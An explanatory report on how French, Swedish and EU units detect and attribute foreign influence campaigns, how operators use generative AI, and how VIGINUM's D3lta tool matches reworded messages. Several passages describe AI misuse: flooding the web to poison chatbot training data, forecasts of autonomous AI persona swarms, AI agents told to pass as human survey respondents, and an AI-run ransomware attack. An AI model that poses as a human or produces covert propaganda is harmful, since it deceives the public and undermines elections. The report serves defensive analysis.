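# How well state rapid-response units detect and counter AI-generated influence campaigns

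## Which state bodies watch for foreign influence campaigns, and what can they do?

In a covert foreign influence campaign, people abroad, often working for a state, try to sway another country's public debate while posing as ordinary participants in it. Since 2015, the European Union and several European governments have set up teams that look for such campaigns online, try to identify who runs them, and warn the public, election candidates and social media companies. The main ones are VIGINUM in France, the Psychological Defence Agency in Sweden, and the teams of the European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service.

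During the Paris mayoral race of March 2026, somebody copied the campaign website of Pierre-Yves Bournazel, a centre-right candidate, and added invented promises. One of these, according to Briefly's *No, the Pompidou Centre isn't being turned into migrant housing*, was to convert the Pompidou Centre, an art museum closed for renovation, into a "facility for homeless migrants". Bournazel made a formal complaint. VIGINUM's deputy head, Anne-Sophie Dhiver, later told Pédech (2026), in *Ingérences numériques étrangères*, that the copy was the work of Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation that the unit already knew well. To establish this, VIGINUM had to notice one fake site among everything people publish about a local election, then show that it came from abroad and was part of an organised operation rather than a local rival's prank. VIGINUM has no legal power to order such a site taken down.

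### What the terms mean

The EU calls the problem foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI). In its fourth FIMI report, the EEAS (2026) defines it as a "mostly non-illegal pattern of behaviour" that threatens or could harm values, procedures and political processes. The behaviour must be manipulative, intentional and coordinated, and the actors can be states, non-state groups or their proxies. The definition does not mention whether the content is true or false. Because most FIMI breaks no law, a unit that finds it often has no grounds for arrests or seizures.

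An *incident* is one deceptive action by such an actor, such as the copied Bournazel site. Analysts describe an incident by its observable traces (posts, accounts, web domains) and the techniques behind them. A *campaign* is several related incidents with a common objective, such as a run of fakes about French candidates before the same vote.

*Coordinated inauthentic behaviour* means networks of fake or deceptive accounts that act together while hiding what they are. VIGINUM reported an example in June 2026 from an operation it named Rokh Solis, which attacked the left-wing party La France Insoumise. At least 21 Facebook accounts posted the same link under one candidate's post between 00:01 and 00:02 one night. The operation also used a *persona*, an invented identity with a name and a history. "Sophie" was supposedly a former colleague of a Marseille candidate, and had a blog, an X account,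 a Facebook page and a video of a woman filmed from behind.

An *information manipulation set* is the lasting digital footprint of a persistent operation, made up of the accounts, sites, tools and habits that analysts presume belong to one actor, even if they do not know which. Storm-1516 is one such set, or *mode opératoire informationnel* as French officials call it, and its habits are fairly regular. *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation* describes how throwaway accounts first post false claims built from photo montages, AI-generated images, deepfakes or hired actors, and how pro-Russian channels, paid influencers and a network of hundreds of fake news sites then amplify them. Analysts who know this pattern can recognise the next case, but the EEAS warns against confusing the set with the state, organisation or person behind it.

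Officials use "operation", "campaign" and "incident" inconsistently, which makes their figures hard to compare. VIGINUM's 2025 technical report on Storm-1516 analysed 77 "information operations". On the day it came out, the French Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025) called them 77 "campaigns". The EEAS would probably class many of them as incidents. Published totals for VIGINUM's work also differ. The Haut-commissariat à la stratégie et au plan's *Contre les ingérences, pour un nouveau bouclier démocratique, français et européen* (2026) credits the unit with 174 cases linked to foreign interference since 2021, while VIGINUM's head told parliament of around 300 operations in 2024 alone. Either the lower figure is out of date or the two figures cover different things.

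### From detection to response

VIGINUM's head, Marc-Antoine Brillant, described the agency's role at a closed hearing in April 2026, the record of which the Assemblée nationale later published as *Compte rendu n° 58* (2026). VIGINUM handles *detection*, which means noticing that activity is artificial and coordinated, and *characterisation*, which means showing from open sources that the activity meets the legal definition of foreign interference. Its work ends there. Brillant said that characterisation consists of collecting and analysing clues, while a prosecution or a diplomatic response needs proof.

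*Technical attribution* means linking a campaign to an operator with evidence. In France, services other than VIGINUM do this, notably the intelligence agencies, which have a specific mandate for it. *Political attribution* follows when a government decides to name the responsible state or organisation in public, as the Foreign Ministry did on 6 May 2025 when it blamed Russian actors for Storm-1516. Press reports often treat the two steps as one. When Al-Monitor (2026) reported that VIGINUM had accused a Russian group "tied to military intelligence" over the Bournazel site, it credited the unit with a conclusion that rests partly on other services' work and on a decision by ministers.

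Naming a culprit is a political choice, so it invites suspicion. At the April hearing, the left-wing deputy Arnaud Le Gall argued that governments find it easier to name a hostile state than a friendly one. He said France had blamed a Russian operation for the attack on Bournazel but had blamed nobody for the attacks on La France Insoumise, though the press had traced those to Israeli companies. Nicolas Roche, the secretary general for defence and national security, to whom VIGINUM reports, replied that the second case needed more time because the infrastructure was new, while Storm-1516, the Russian operation, was already familiar. His answer held up reasonably well, because in June VIGINUM publicly pointed to an Israeli company, but it could not establish the operators' exact role.

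The response involves more people than any other stage. Platforms suspend accounts, domain registries suspend websites, courts can order measures against content, and the Foreign Ministry answers hostile claims in public, including through an X account named French Response. EU governments can agree sanctions. Public exposure is also a response, but it can hinder attribution because operators may drop the infrastructure investigators are still tracing once a unit announces its findings. Roche told the deputies that outside election periods, France prefers to let an operation run so that investigators can trace it as far back as possible. During an election campaign, France publishes its findings early.

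Detecting a campaign, establishing who was behind it and stopping it are separate tasks, and success at one does not guarantee success at the others. France detected Storm-1516 and named Russia as responsible, but the campaign continued. According to Brillant, VIGINUM had counted more than 160 Storm-1516 operations by April 2026, up from 77 in the May 2025 report. VIGINUM also detected the Rokh Solis campaign and found that few people had come across it, but could not say who had ordered it. A platform can also close a network for breaking its terms of use without learning who ran it.

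VIGINUM measures visibility, meaning how far content spread, and French officials are careful not to claim that they know whether a campaign changed anyone's mind. Brillant told the deputies that no serious study had yet produced a reliable way to measure impact, which VIGINUM defines as a change in behaviour. As an example, Brillant cited a set of fake accounts linked to the Baku Initiative Group, a supposed NGO from Azerbaijan that was active over New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific. The accounts drew only a few dozen views, but Brillant thought they had probably hardened the positions of some pro-independence leaders.

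### The bodies and their powers

The EEAS has worked on foreign manipulation since 2015. It monitors campaigns worldwide, publishes an annual threat report and maintains common methods for describing incidents. Since March 2019 there has also been a Rapid Alert System, a network and online platform through which EU states and institutions share information on disinformation, and whose use EU auditors have since examined. (The similarly named Rapid Response System is a separate channel, under the EU's disinformation code, through which fact-checkers and civil society groups flag urgent election content to platforms.)

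The EEAS has limited means of acting on what it finds. It wants to become the operational "sword" beside the European Democracy Shield, a plan that a French Sénat report describes as a coordinated European response to disinformation. But the measures it has in mind, such as sanctions, law enforcement and platform regulation, depend largely on others, and the EEAS calls the powers of member states "essential" to the plan. Some of those states want to keep it that way. Roche told a hearing in March, roughly, that there is no European VIGINUM and there won't be one (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 40*, 2026). By Brillant's account, France also made sure that the new European centre for democratic resilience would have no mandate to monitor public debate inside member states, which France regards as a matter of national sovereignty.

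VIGINUM dates from two decrees of July and December 2021. It belongs to the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which is under the prime minister. Its budget rose in both 2025 and 2026, and Roche said in March that staffing was now more of a difficulty than money. The unit works only from open sources and is not an intelligence service. The data protection authority and an ethics and scientific committee oversee its work. Relying on open sources makes it harder to identify who is behind a campaign, because operators increasingly work through private contractors. Dhiver told Pédech that VIGINUM could not use open-source methods to trace Rokh Solis back to whoever might have commissioned it.

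Until 2026, VIGINUM's rules also limited it to collecting data from platforms with more than five million unique visitors a month, although some operations begin in much smaller and more closed online spaces. A decree published in February 2026 removed the threshold and let the unit keep data somewhat longer. In exchange, the decree gave the ethics committee wider powers to supervise data collection and required it to publish an opinion on the unit's annual report.

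Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency opened on 1 January 2022. *Countering Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference* (Linna, 2025) traces the idea behind it to a board that Sweden set up in 1954 to prepare for wartime propaganda. The government closed the last of the specialised bodies in 2009, when the threat seemed to have gone, and began rebuilding after Russia annexed Crimea. In Ukrinform's *Sweden began rebuilding its total defense system after annexation of Crimea* (2026), the agency's director general, Magnus Hjort, said it had 85 people.

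The Swedish mandate is broader than the French one in some ways and narrower in others. One department finds and investigates foreign campaigns, as VIGINUM does, while another trains the rest of society to cope with them. The agency can supplement open sources with secret intelligence, which VIGINUM cannot. But as Linna describes its remit, the agency presumes that a foreign state is behind the activity, whereas the French rules also cover private actors. The agency may only advise and support others. It cannot intervene in individual cases where someone creates or spreads false material, because doing so might polarise Swedish politics. With 85 people, it could not visit every municipality before the September 2026 elections, so it prepared an information package for them and trained people to train others.

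Brillant said that VIGINUM has no real equivalent outside Sweden. Germany has recognised the problem but still lacks a French-style defence, according to EUalive's *Germany is exposed to sharper Russian disinformation*. Hjort told Ukrinform that an agency like Sweden's was recently proposed in the United Kingdom. The Swedes work regularly with Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation.

VIGINUM and the Swedish agency look only at foreign activity, for similar reasons. A state body that monitored what citizens say to each other about politics would be hard to distinguish from a censor. This leaves a gap when a foreign operation pays or persuades local people to spread its message.

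VIGINUM also cannot order anyone to remove content. It reports fake accounts that break a platform's terms of use to the platform, which decides whether to act. For websites with a .fr address, it alerts AFNIC, the registry for French domains, which asks the registered owner to confirm their identity and suspends the site if nobody answers. A 2018 French law lets judges order urgent measures against false information before an election, and Roche said an urgent ruling can come within 48 hours. But the law covers only national elections, so it did not apply to the Paris mayoral race. A 2026 bill in the Sénat would extend it to all political elections and create a similar procedure for false information that harms certain fundamental interests of the nation.

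### What counts as interference in France

French rules have their own category, *foreign digital interference*, which is narrower than FIMI and marks the edge of VIGINUM's remit. An operation has to meet four conditions:

- A foreign actor is involved, whether or not it is a state.
- The content is manifestly inaccurate or misleading.
- The spread is artificial or automated, massive and deliberate.
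- The operation is liable to harm the fundamental interests of the nation.

VIGINUM's report on Rokh Solis has a chapter on each condition, which helps show what satisfies them. The evidence of foreign involvement included Hebrew characters in one site's metadata and a TikTok account located in Israel. From this, VIGINUM inferred the "at least indirect" involvement of a foreign actor. This condition is much easier to meet than attribution, because the unit has to show that somebody abroad took part but need not identify them.

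The condition on content is also weaker than it sounds. Roche told the Assemblée nationale in March that artificial amplification and the gravity of the harm matter most. Brillant estimated that about 80 percent of the material is true but used misleadingly. Roche said at both hearings that VIGINUM is no "ministry of truth". Its analysts spend most of their effort on how material is distributed, such as through fake accounts and cloned sites.

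Open propaganda does not meet the condition on how content spreads. If a foreign politician backs a French candidate from their own account, nobody is hiding and the audience is real. At the April hearing, Roche applied this reasoning to Donald Trump's political movement, saying that someone with 60 million followers neither needs nor wants to hide. Dhiver likewise told Pédech that this was influence rather than interference, and outside VIGINUM's scope. But in March Roche had listed non-state actors from the same movement among those who persistently run interference operations against France. The two statements are compatible if the movement campaigns mostly in the open and conducts a little covert activity as well, but Roche did not say so.

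The Green deputy Jérémie Iordanoff objected that the result is the same either way, a shift in public opinion at election time, and asked why France had no observatory for open influence. His objection is hard to answer if the aim is to shield voters from foreign pressure. The best reply is probably that a service under the prime minister that assessed open political speech would soon be assessing opinions, including those of French citizens who repeat that speech. France leaves open hostility to the Foreign Ministry, which watches for it and argues against it. It is still a little odd that a foreign company running fake accounts purely for advertising money can meet all four conditions, which do not require a political motive, while an openly declared effort to swing a French election can reach far more voters and never enter VIGINUM's figures.

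## What has generative AI changed in influence campaigns?

Covert campaigns produced content in bulk before generative AI existed. At the height of its interference in the 2016 US election, Russia's Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 people publishing almost 1,000 items a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. Generative models, which produce text, images, sound or video on request, can now do much of that work. They have made campaign material cheaper and quicker to produce, and there is fairly good evidence that machine-written propaganda persuades readers about as well as human-written propaganda. There is much less evidence that they have solved the problem of getting real people to look at the material.

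### What operators use the models for

The clearest record of AI-generated articles comes from DC Weekly, a fake American news site with invented journalists. The site seems to have been an early part of Storm-1516. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) connects it to later sites that the security company Recorded Future studied as "CopyCop", and the EEAS treats CopyCop and Storm-1516 as the same operation.

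Most of what DC Weekly published was news from other outlets, which made the site look real. The operators planted invented stories among it, such as one that President Zelenskyy of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated that story on social media. From September 2023 the operators had a language model rewrite the borrowed news with a political slant. They revealed this by sometimes publishing the model's notes along with the article. According to one note, the text "favors Republicans and Trump while portraying Democrats and Biden in a negative light". Other leaked notes contained importance scores for articles, so the operators were probably using the model to choose stories as well.

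Storm-1516 has since grown much larger. The EEAS counted 453 websites that Storm-1516 set up in 2025, in five networks aimed at German, American, French, Moldovan and general audiences. According to the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), at least 20 of the operations VIGINUM analysed in its 2025 report were meant to discredit a candidate in a national election or help one more favourable to Russia. VIGINUM linked Storm-1516 to several people in Russia, including John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer living there in exile.

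Storm-1516's best-known products are videos, some with cloned voices. In August 2026 it used deepfakes and manipulated voices against Raphaël Glucksmann, a likely candidate for the French presidency, and his partner, the journalist Léa Salamé, according to a machine-written entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *AI-Driven Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets French Presidential Candidate* (2026). But Storm-1516 also does a lot by hand. It hires actors, and before the Moldovan elections of 2025 it produced footage of polling stations offline.

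Matryoshka, also called Operation Overload, relies more heavily on generated sound and images. It makes short videos that appear to come from trusted organisations, and it emails its fakes to newsrooms and fact-checkers, apparently to waste their time. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload*, written with the research group Reset Tech, recorded more than 700 such emails from September 2024 onwards and found that the operation had impersonated over 180 people and institutions. On X and Bluesky, one set of accounts posts the videos and a second set reshares them.

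A typical Matryoshka fake starts with real footage. WIRED's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* (2025) describes one case in which the operators took a video of an academic talking about a prize she had won and replaced her voice with a clone that discussed the German elections. This is simpler than generating a whole video, and the face and setting are genuine. Many of the videos that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank, examined in early 2025 also combined real footage with an AI-generated voice. Researchers used an image-analysis tool to trace some of Matryoshka's still images of Muslim migrants rioting in Berlin and Paris to Flux AI, an image generator from a German company. WIRED reported that the tool gave a 99 percent likelihood, so the match is probable but not certain. The company said it builds in metadata that identifies generated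 images, but the researchers found no such metadata in the images they reviewed.

Doppelganger shows how much a campaign can do without generative AI. Two Russian companies under EU sanctions, the Social Design Agency and Struktura, run it by copying the websites of newspapers such as *Der Spiegel* and *Le Point* at slightly altered addresses, which needs no language model. The Social Design Agency also runs a set of invented news brands, of which RRN is the best known. The EEAS found many AI-generated articles on these sites, alongside others by people affiliated with a Moscow university. But the brands together published only about 15 articles a week, which a couple of writers could have managed.

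The better examples of AI translation and persona-building are Chinese. The EEAS describes a network of about twelve websites, called Falsos Amigos, that used AI to translate and paraphrase articles from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN so that they looked original. The network also generated profile pictures and logos with the image model DALL-E, and some of the prompts remained in the file names. Paperwall, another network of Chinese-aligned sites, publishes poor automated translations within hours of the originals, but the EEAS found no clear evidence that it uses a language model.

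It is harder to establish whether AI models also run the accounts that post this material. TikTok disrupted more than 13,000 inauthentic accounts around the Moldovan elections, but the EEAS describes their comments only as "potentially AI-generated". Ordinary scripts can like, reshare and post on a schedule without generative AI. Operators can also rent a bot network. The EEAS found one on X that promoted both Matryoshka and Spamouflage, a Chinese-aligned operation, and seemed to work from lists of posts supplied by customers.

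Portal Kombat, also known as the Pravda network, may be aimed partly at software. It poses as a news aggregator, and in 2025 it published around 10,000 articles a day across 101 websites, including new ones for the Basque Country and for Republika Srpska in Bosnia. It is suspected of flooding the web to get its claims into the training data of language models, so that chatbots repeat them as fact. Analysts call this *LLM grooming*.

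The evidence that the sites are meant to groom chatbots is circumstantial. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) points out that they duplicate one another, are awkward to read and have few human visitors. This would make sense if the intended readers were web crawlers, but also if the operators were paid by volume. The EEAS's 2026 report is inconsistent. In the foreword, Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, presents grooming as something operators are already doing, while the analysts' chapter says only that Portal Kombat is "suspected" of it. Neither gives a measured effect on chatbots' answers.

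Russian operations mostly seem to use AI tools that anyone can get. Hanhijärvi (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation*, concludes that Russia-linked groups rely on these tools and cannot put significant resources into building their own, whereas China-linked groups can draw on strong domestic models. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), which reviews abuse reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, finds that hostile users mainly use AI to speed up work they were already doing.

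### How many incidents involve AI?

The EEAS found AI-related techniques in 147 of the 540 incidents it recorded in 2025, or 27 percent. The year before, it found them in 41 of the 505 incidents covered by its previous annual report, or about 8 percent. The EEAS presents this as growth of about 259 percent in the count, but the share is a better measure because the total number of incidents changes from year to year.

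Some accounts have misreported these figures. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine (2026), in *Russia and China Stepping up Hybrid Pressure on the EU's Information Space*, wrote that all 540 incidents involved AI, compared with 180 the year before. The EEAS does not give the figure of 180, which may have come from dividing 540 by three after reading that AI incidents had more than tripled.

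Some of the rise probably reflects analysts looking harder. Generated text often has no visible marks, and the DC Weekly case came to light through the operators' carelessness. The EEAS also says that its choice of what to monitor shapes its trends, and it does not cover all regions or languages. If it watched Matryoshka more closely in 2025, for instance, its AI count would have gone up even if operators used AI no more than before.

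But closer attention could explain the whole increase only if the true share had been 27 percent in both years. In that case, about 137 of the 505 earlier incidents would have involved AI, and analysts would have missed around 96 of them, or 70 percent. That seems unlikely for cloned voices and generated images, which people were already looking for in 2024, but more believable for text. Most of the increase is therefore probably real, though the exact size of the increase is unreliable.

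An incident counts toward the 27 percent if AI helped to produce or distribute the content, whether it supplied a logo or the entire video. The figure does not show how many of those incidents would have been impossible, or even much harder, without AI.

### Output, persuasion and cost

DC Weekly is useful for measuring AI's effects because it switched to AI abruptly, on or about 20 September 2023. Until then, its operators copied articles almost word for word, largely from the American site The Gateway Pundit and from RT, the Russian state broadcaster. Afterwards they used a model to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media. Wack and colleagues had collected nearly every post before the operation became public, so they could compare articles from before and after the switch, using 22,889 published from April to November 2023.

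After the site switched to a generative model, its daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. This comparison is cautious because the site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, and Wack and colleagues used the busier period before that as their baseline. They could not rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time, such as hiring staff. The model replaced copying and pasting, which was already very cheap, so a campaign that had been paying writers might have gained more.

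The site's subject matter changed too. Wack and colleagues first used a statistical model that estimates how much of each article belongs to each of 28 topics. They then calculated the entropy of those proportions,

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{28} p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of topic $i$. An article on a single topic scores zero, and a more mixed article scores higher. The average went from 0.29 to 0.45, which they interpret as a broader range of topics. I would be too quick to accept that from this measure alone: a site could cover all 28 topics, one per article, and still score zero.

 

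A second test gives better support. Wack and colleagues used another model to score articles for particular subjects. Between June and October, the average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime. The increases remained after they controlled for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel. It is unclear whether the operators intended this, since it could have been a side effect of the new sources.

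To measure persuasion, Wack and colleagues randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it. In a preregistered survey experiment, they showed the articles to American adults and asked how far each reader agreed with the article's main claim. The final analysis included 880 participants. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially. The older ones raised it slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the website equally credible in both cases. This fits with an earlier experiment by Goldstein and colleagues, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), whose design Wack and colleagues largely reused.

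The operators more than doubled their output without a detectable loss of quality. The experiment was limited, however, because participants were paid to read the articles, and most people would never have come across them on the open web. The model was also from the GPT-3 generation, so the result probably understates what a campaign could do with text now.

WIRED reported that researchers found 230 separate Matryoshka items between July 2023 and June 2024, then 587 in the eight months to May 2025, almost four times as many per month. The researchers attributed the jump to free consumer AI tools, which let the operators make several versions of the same story. This is plausible, but Matryoshka did not switch to AI abruptly, as DC Weekly did, and researchers also get better at finding an operation's output after tracking it for two years.

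Few published figures show what a campaign pays per article or persona. The closest ones from 2026 are for fake survey respondents. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) had nine AI agents complete an online questionnaire with written answers, for a total of 360 runs. For each run, the agent was given an invented age and sex and told to identify as human. A run cost between $0.04 and $1.81 among the agents with a listed price. Models that run on the user's own computer cost only the electricity.

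At those prices, a thousand completed questionnaires would cost between $40 and about $1,800. This covers only the writing and clicking. An influence campaign also needs personas that last for months rather than minutes, and accounts that the platform does not suspend. Still, the figures suggest that the cost of writing and clicking is now too small to hold back a state, or even a modest private contractor.

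### Does anyone engage with the material?

The EEAS says that much of the AI-generated material of 2025 was low in quality and drew little organic engagement (reactions from real users rather than from the campaign's own accounts). It cites AI-generated videos from Storm-1516 and Matryoshka, which it says an average viewer could easily recognise as fake.

Elsewhere in the same report, however, the EEAS describes Storm-1516 as the only such operation that wins organic engagement and enters real public debates, with content that gets between 5,000 and 4 million views. Both statements can be true if its generated videos do badly while its other material does well, but the EEAS does not give separate figures for the two. Matryoshka has also had occasional successes. In 2025, 13 TikTok accounts collected 3 million views for its videos before the platform demoted them, according to WIRED. Views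 are weak evidence of interest, and some operations inflate them. The EEAS says Doppelganger did so on X without producing any authentic engagement.

One digest's summary of a study of the October 2025 Dutch parliamentary election seems to point the other way, but the study itself contains a different result. The digest, from the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026), said the study found that "some deepfake posts" drew 23 times more engagement than standard political content. The study, *Dutch Parliamentary Elections 2025* (2026), is by the Hybrid Election Integrity Observatory (HEIO), a consortium of five research and civil society organisations. HEIO's researchers collected more than 65,000 posts from 3,448 politically relevant accounts, ran the images through an AI detector and had people check everything it flagged. They confirmed that 845 posts, or 1.3 percent, had AI-generated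 visuals.

On Facebook, the median AI post drew about 23 times the engagement of the median post without AI. On TikTok, posts without AI did significantly better, and on Instagram and X there was no significant difference. Around half of the AI images were the equivalent of stock photos, such as landscapes and smiling volunteers, and only a minority were deepfakes.

One page may explain much of the Facebook result. It supported Geert Wilders, the leader of the far-right PVV, and sometimes posted dozens of generated images a day, many of them attacking migrants and political opponents. HEIO put its total at 74 million views between June and October 2025. The page was domestic, and the weekly *De Groene Amsterdammer* had already revealed that two PVV members of parliament were creating and sharing its content. With only 845 AI posts across all platforms, a page that busy could easily have pulled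 the Facebook median towards its own numbers. HEIO accepts that the page explains the pattern for the PVV, but it also found an advantage for AI posts from some other small and fringe parties.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they looked at different kinds of accounts. The EEAS studied foreign operations, most of whose accounts have no genuine following, while HEIO looked mainly at Dutch parties, politicians and commentators, who already have one. Generated images can do very well when an established page posts them to a receptive audience, but a newly created foreign account may not be able to do the same. The suspicious foreign activity that HEIO found was of an older kind. About 23,000 accounts from Vietnam liked posts by the left-wing leader Frans Timmermans, and 550 X accounts from Nigeria, Ghana and Ivory Coast shared political content. HEIO could not link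 the African accounts to a state.

This may also explain why Storm-1516 does better than the rest. It pays influencers who already have an audience, which a model cannot generate.

### Persona networks that run themselves

Some researchers expect AI to take over distribution as well. Schroeder and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers whose paper later appeared in *Science*, forecast "malicious AI swarms", in which a single operator could control thousands of personas. They define a swarm by five properties, and the operations known so far match them only in part:

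- **Lasting identities with memory.** Campaigns do keep personas going for long periods, but none of the four Russian operations is known to have a model running one and remembering its earlier conversations.
- **A shared goal pursued in varied ways.** Matryoshka's accounts mostly reshare identical videos.
- **Adaptation in real time.** Matryoshka can respond to breaking news within a day or two, which a human team could also do.
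- **Little human oversight.** DC Weekly comes closest, since nobody seems to have read some of its articles before they went out.
- **Activity across several platforms.** This is already routine.

Schroeder and colleagues write that swarms might create a false impression that most people hold some view, or harass a politician with thousands of seemingly unconnected critics, but that how well this works would depend on how platforms rank and moderate content. They also expect some trends to counteract these harms, such as users moving to smaller communities or relying more on outlets they trust.

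The disagreement is about why earlier campaigns had so little effect. Schroeder and colleagues cite the Internet Research Agency's activity on Twitter in 2016, where one percent of users saw 70 percent of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They take this to illustrate the limits of human labour, which AI could remove. But if the problem was that the material mostly reached a small group, producing more of it would not have helped much. Operators would have needed to find receptive communities, join them and win followers there. Schroeder and colleagues do predict that AI will make this possible, and it is the most important part of their forecast because it would give operators the audience they now have to buy.

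No operation described here has done it yet. *IO Factory*, an August 2026 paper, studies AI-run influence campaigns in a simulation, with artificial civilians as the audience. But agents can already complete some hostile operations by themselves. In July 2026, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, researchers documented the first ransomware attack carried out entirely by a language model. A swarm that worked as Schroeder and colleagues describe would also be harder to notice than anything the European units have caught so far, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence that there are none.

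## How do the units detect a campaign, and which clues does generated content remove?

Analysts usually detect a campaign by looking for signs that supposedly separate people or publications belong to a single operation. A single false or AI-written post seldom reveals one, because plenty of honest people post things that are wrong, and many of them now write with AI. The French government's *Stratégie nationale de lutte contre les manipulations de l'information d'origine étrangère* makes it official policy for 2026 to 2030 that the state should act on inauthentic behaviour and on how material spreads, rather than on the content itself.

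### Repetition, timing and infrastructure

The most familiar clue is repeated content. The easiest way for an operator to fill a hundred accounts is to paste the same message into all of them. Rewording or translating it convincingly used to require people who knew the language. Accounts that keep sharing the same obscure link provide a similar clue.

Timing also gives accounts away. Twenty-one Rokh Solis accounts posted the same link within about a minute, which strangers would hardly do by chance. Even a single account's timing can look suspicious. Brillant told the deputies in April that a bot is easy to detect because it is a program with a certain frequency of activity. Analysts can also compare the dates when accounts were created and the hours when they stop posting.

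The third kind of clue is infrastructure, meaning the technical services a campaign needs to exist online, such as domain names and web hosting. The EEAS gives the example of linked website domains that the same people operate and that send each other traffic. Web pages and images also often carry metadata, which is stored information about how and when someone made the file. VIGINUM found a clue of this kind in the Rokh Solis metadata, which contained Hebrew characters.

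Generative AI affects some of these clues more than others. It lets operators reword and translate text with almost no effort. It may also make timing less revealing. Brillant said that operators increasingly use AI to randomize an account's activity so that it passes for nearly human. He gave no count of such accounts, and his example was Team Jorge, a group of Israeli contractors that journalists from the Forbidden Stories consortium had exposed a few years earlier. A simple script can also vary an account's timing without AI. But generated articles don't change where a fake news site is hosted or who registered it.

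### From a post to its first publisher

VIGINUM's basic method is the "technical pivot", according to the Assemblée nationale's record of the April hearing. An analyst takes one detail of a suspicious item, such as a link or an account name, and searches for everything else that shares it. Each result supplies new details to search for. The analyst aims to trace the material back to its first publisher and then examine what surrounds that publisher. Brillant said this depends more on his staff's expertise than on their tools.

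The Rokh Solis case shows how the pivots connect, although the analysts may not have made them in this order. The burst of identical comments leads to a group of accounts, the link in the comments leads to a website, and the website's technical features lead to other sites and accounts. VIGINUM's technical report describes a network of websites, a range of tools for artificial amplification, and links to an Israeli business angel (a private investor in young companies). VIGINUM could not tell from open sources who had commissioned the work.

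Monnier reports in *Comment Elnet a tenté d'étouffer des candidats LFI pendant les municipales* that the operation prepared a different smear for each of its three targets, although it accused all of them of supporting Hamas. VIGINUM still attributed the three operations to a single author, a connection that comparing texts alone might well have missed.

Pivots vary in strength. Two sites that use the same large hosting company may have nothing else in common, because thousands of others use it too. An unusual file or a private account that appears on both is much better evidence. Finding the first publisher is also difficult. *Rewrite the News* (2026), a study of how news agencies reuse each other's reports, used publication times to identify the likely source, and investigators can sort copies of a rumour the same way. But the earliest copy they can see may not be the first, since somebody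 may have deleted the original or posted it in a closed group. Some operators also use security tools that make pivots extremely difficult, Brillant said, so connecting an operation to its source can take anything from hours to months.

### How D3lta compares messages

A human analyst can recognise two copies of a message but can't search a million posts for reworded ones. VIGINUM wrote an open-source program, D3lta, to do this. According to its download page, it runs on an ordinary processor. *Unmasking information manipulation* (Richard, Giordani and colleagues, 2023), written by VIGINUM staff, explains the method, which compares messages in pairs and measures three distances between them.

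One distance concerns spelling. The program counts the smallest number of characters that it would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one message into the other, which is known as the Levenshtein distance. It then divides by the length of the longer message:

$$\Delta_{\text{spelling}} = \frac{\text{lev}(X_1, X_2)}{\max(|X_1|, |X_2|)}$$

If the result is below 0.31, meaning that less than 31 percent of the characters differ, D3lta labels the pair "copypasta", or near-identical copies. This catches messages with an added hashtag or emoji, or with one word changed.

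Another distance concerns meaning. A neural network turns each message into a list of 512 numbers, called an embedding. Its training gives sentences with similar meanings similar lists, whatever the wording and in any of 16 languages. The distance depends on the angle between the two lists, $E_1$ and $E_2$:

$$\Delta_{\text{meaning}} = \frac{1}{\pi} \arccos\left(\frac{E_1 \cdot E_2}{\lVert E_1 \rVert \, \lVert E_2 \rVert}\right)$$

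The fraction in brackets is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The last distance is 0 if the messages are in the same language and 1 if they are not. When a pair is close in meaning but not in spelling, D3lta labels it a rewording if the language is the same and a translation otherwise.

Take two invented posts:

- "The mayor wants to close the local hospital before winter."
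- "City hall plans on shutting our clinic by the end of autumn."

The two posts contain 20 different words between them and share only one, "the". A program that measures word overlap would score the pair at 1/20, or 5 percent, and not flag it. The posts are also far apart in spelling, but they make nearly the same claim, so an embedding model should place them close together. If it gives them a cosine similarity of 0.85, the distance is arccos(0.85)/π, or about 0.18, which is under the cautious limit of 0.2 that VIGINUM used on real data. D3lta would label the pair a rewording, and would label a French version of the second post a translation.

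Suppose a nurse who has read about the closure writes, "They're shutting our hospital before the cold sets in." Her post would match as well, although nobody told her to write it. People who support the same cause read the same news and borrow each other's arguments. Journalists also borrow from each other. *Rewrite the News* found reused material, mostly reworded, in 52 percent of articles from the Slovenian news agency STA. Closeness in meaning therefore shows that two posts have a common source, which might be an operator or a newspaper.

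Richard and colleagues tested D3lta on 12,000 pairs of short messages. They used ChatGPT to make 3,000 near-copies and 3,000 rewordings, and the translation program DeepL to make 3,000 translations. The other 3,000 pairs were unrelated messages from the same collections. D3lta correctly sorted more than 98 percent of the translations and unrelated pairs, and more than 93 percent of the near-copies and rewordings. It sometimes confused near-copies with rewordings.

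They then ran it on posts from accounts that Twitter had removed in 2021 for promoting the Venezuelan government's messages. Of the 239 accounts left after cleaning the data, 177 had duplicated messages, and most of these fell into two groups. A group of 17 accounts posted only about Alex Saab, a businessman linked to the Venezuelan presidency, and used copies and translations. A larger group of 152 mostly used copies and rewordings, and promoted Mexican politicians, beer and *The Walking Dead*. The difference suggests separate teams or software. The 17 accounts were also all created in the same six days in May 2021 and kept to the same posting hours, which supports the grouping.

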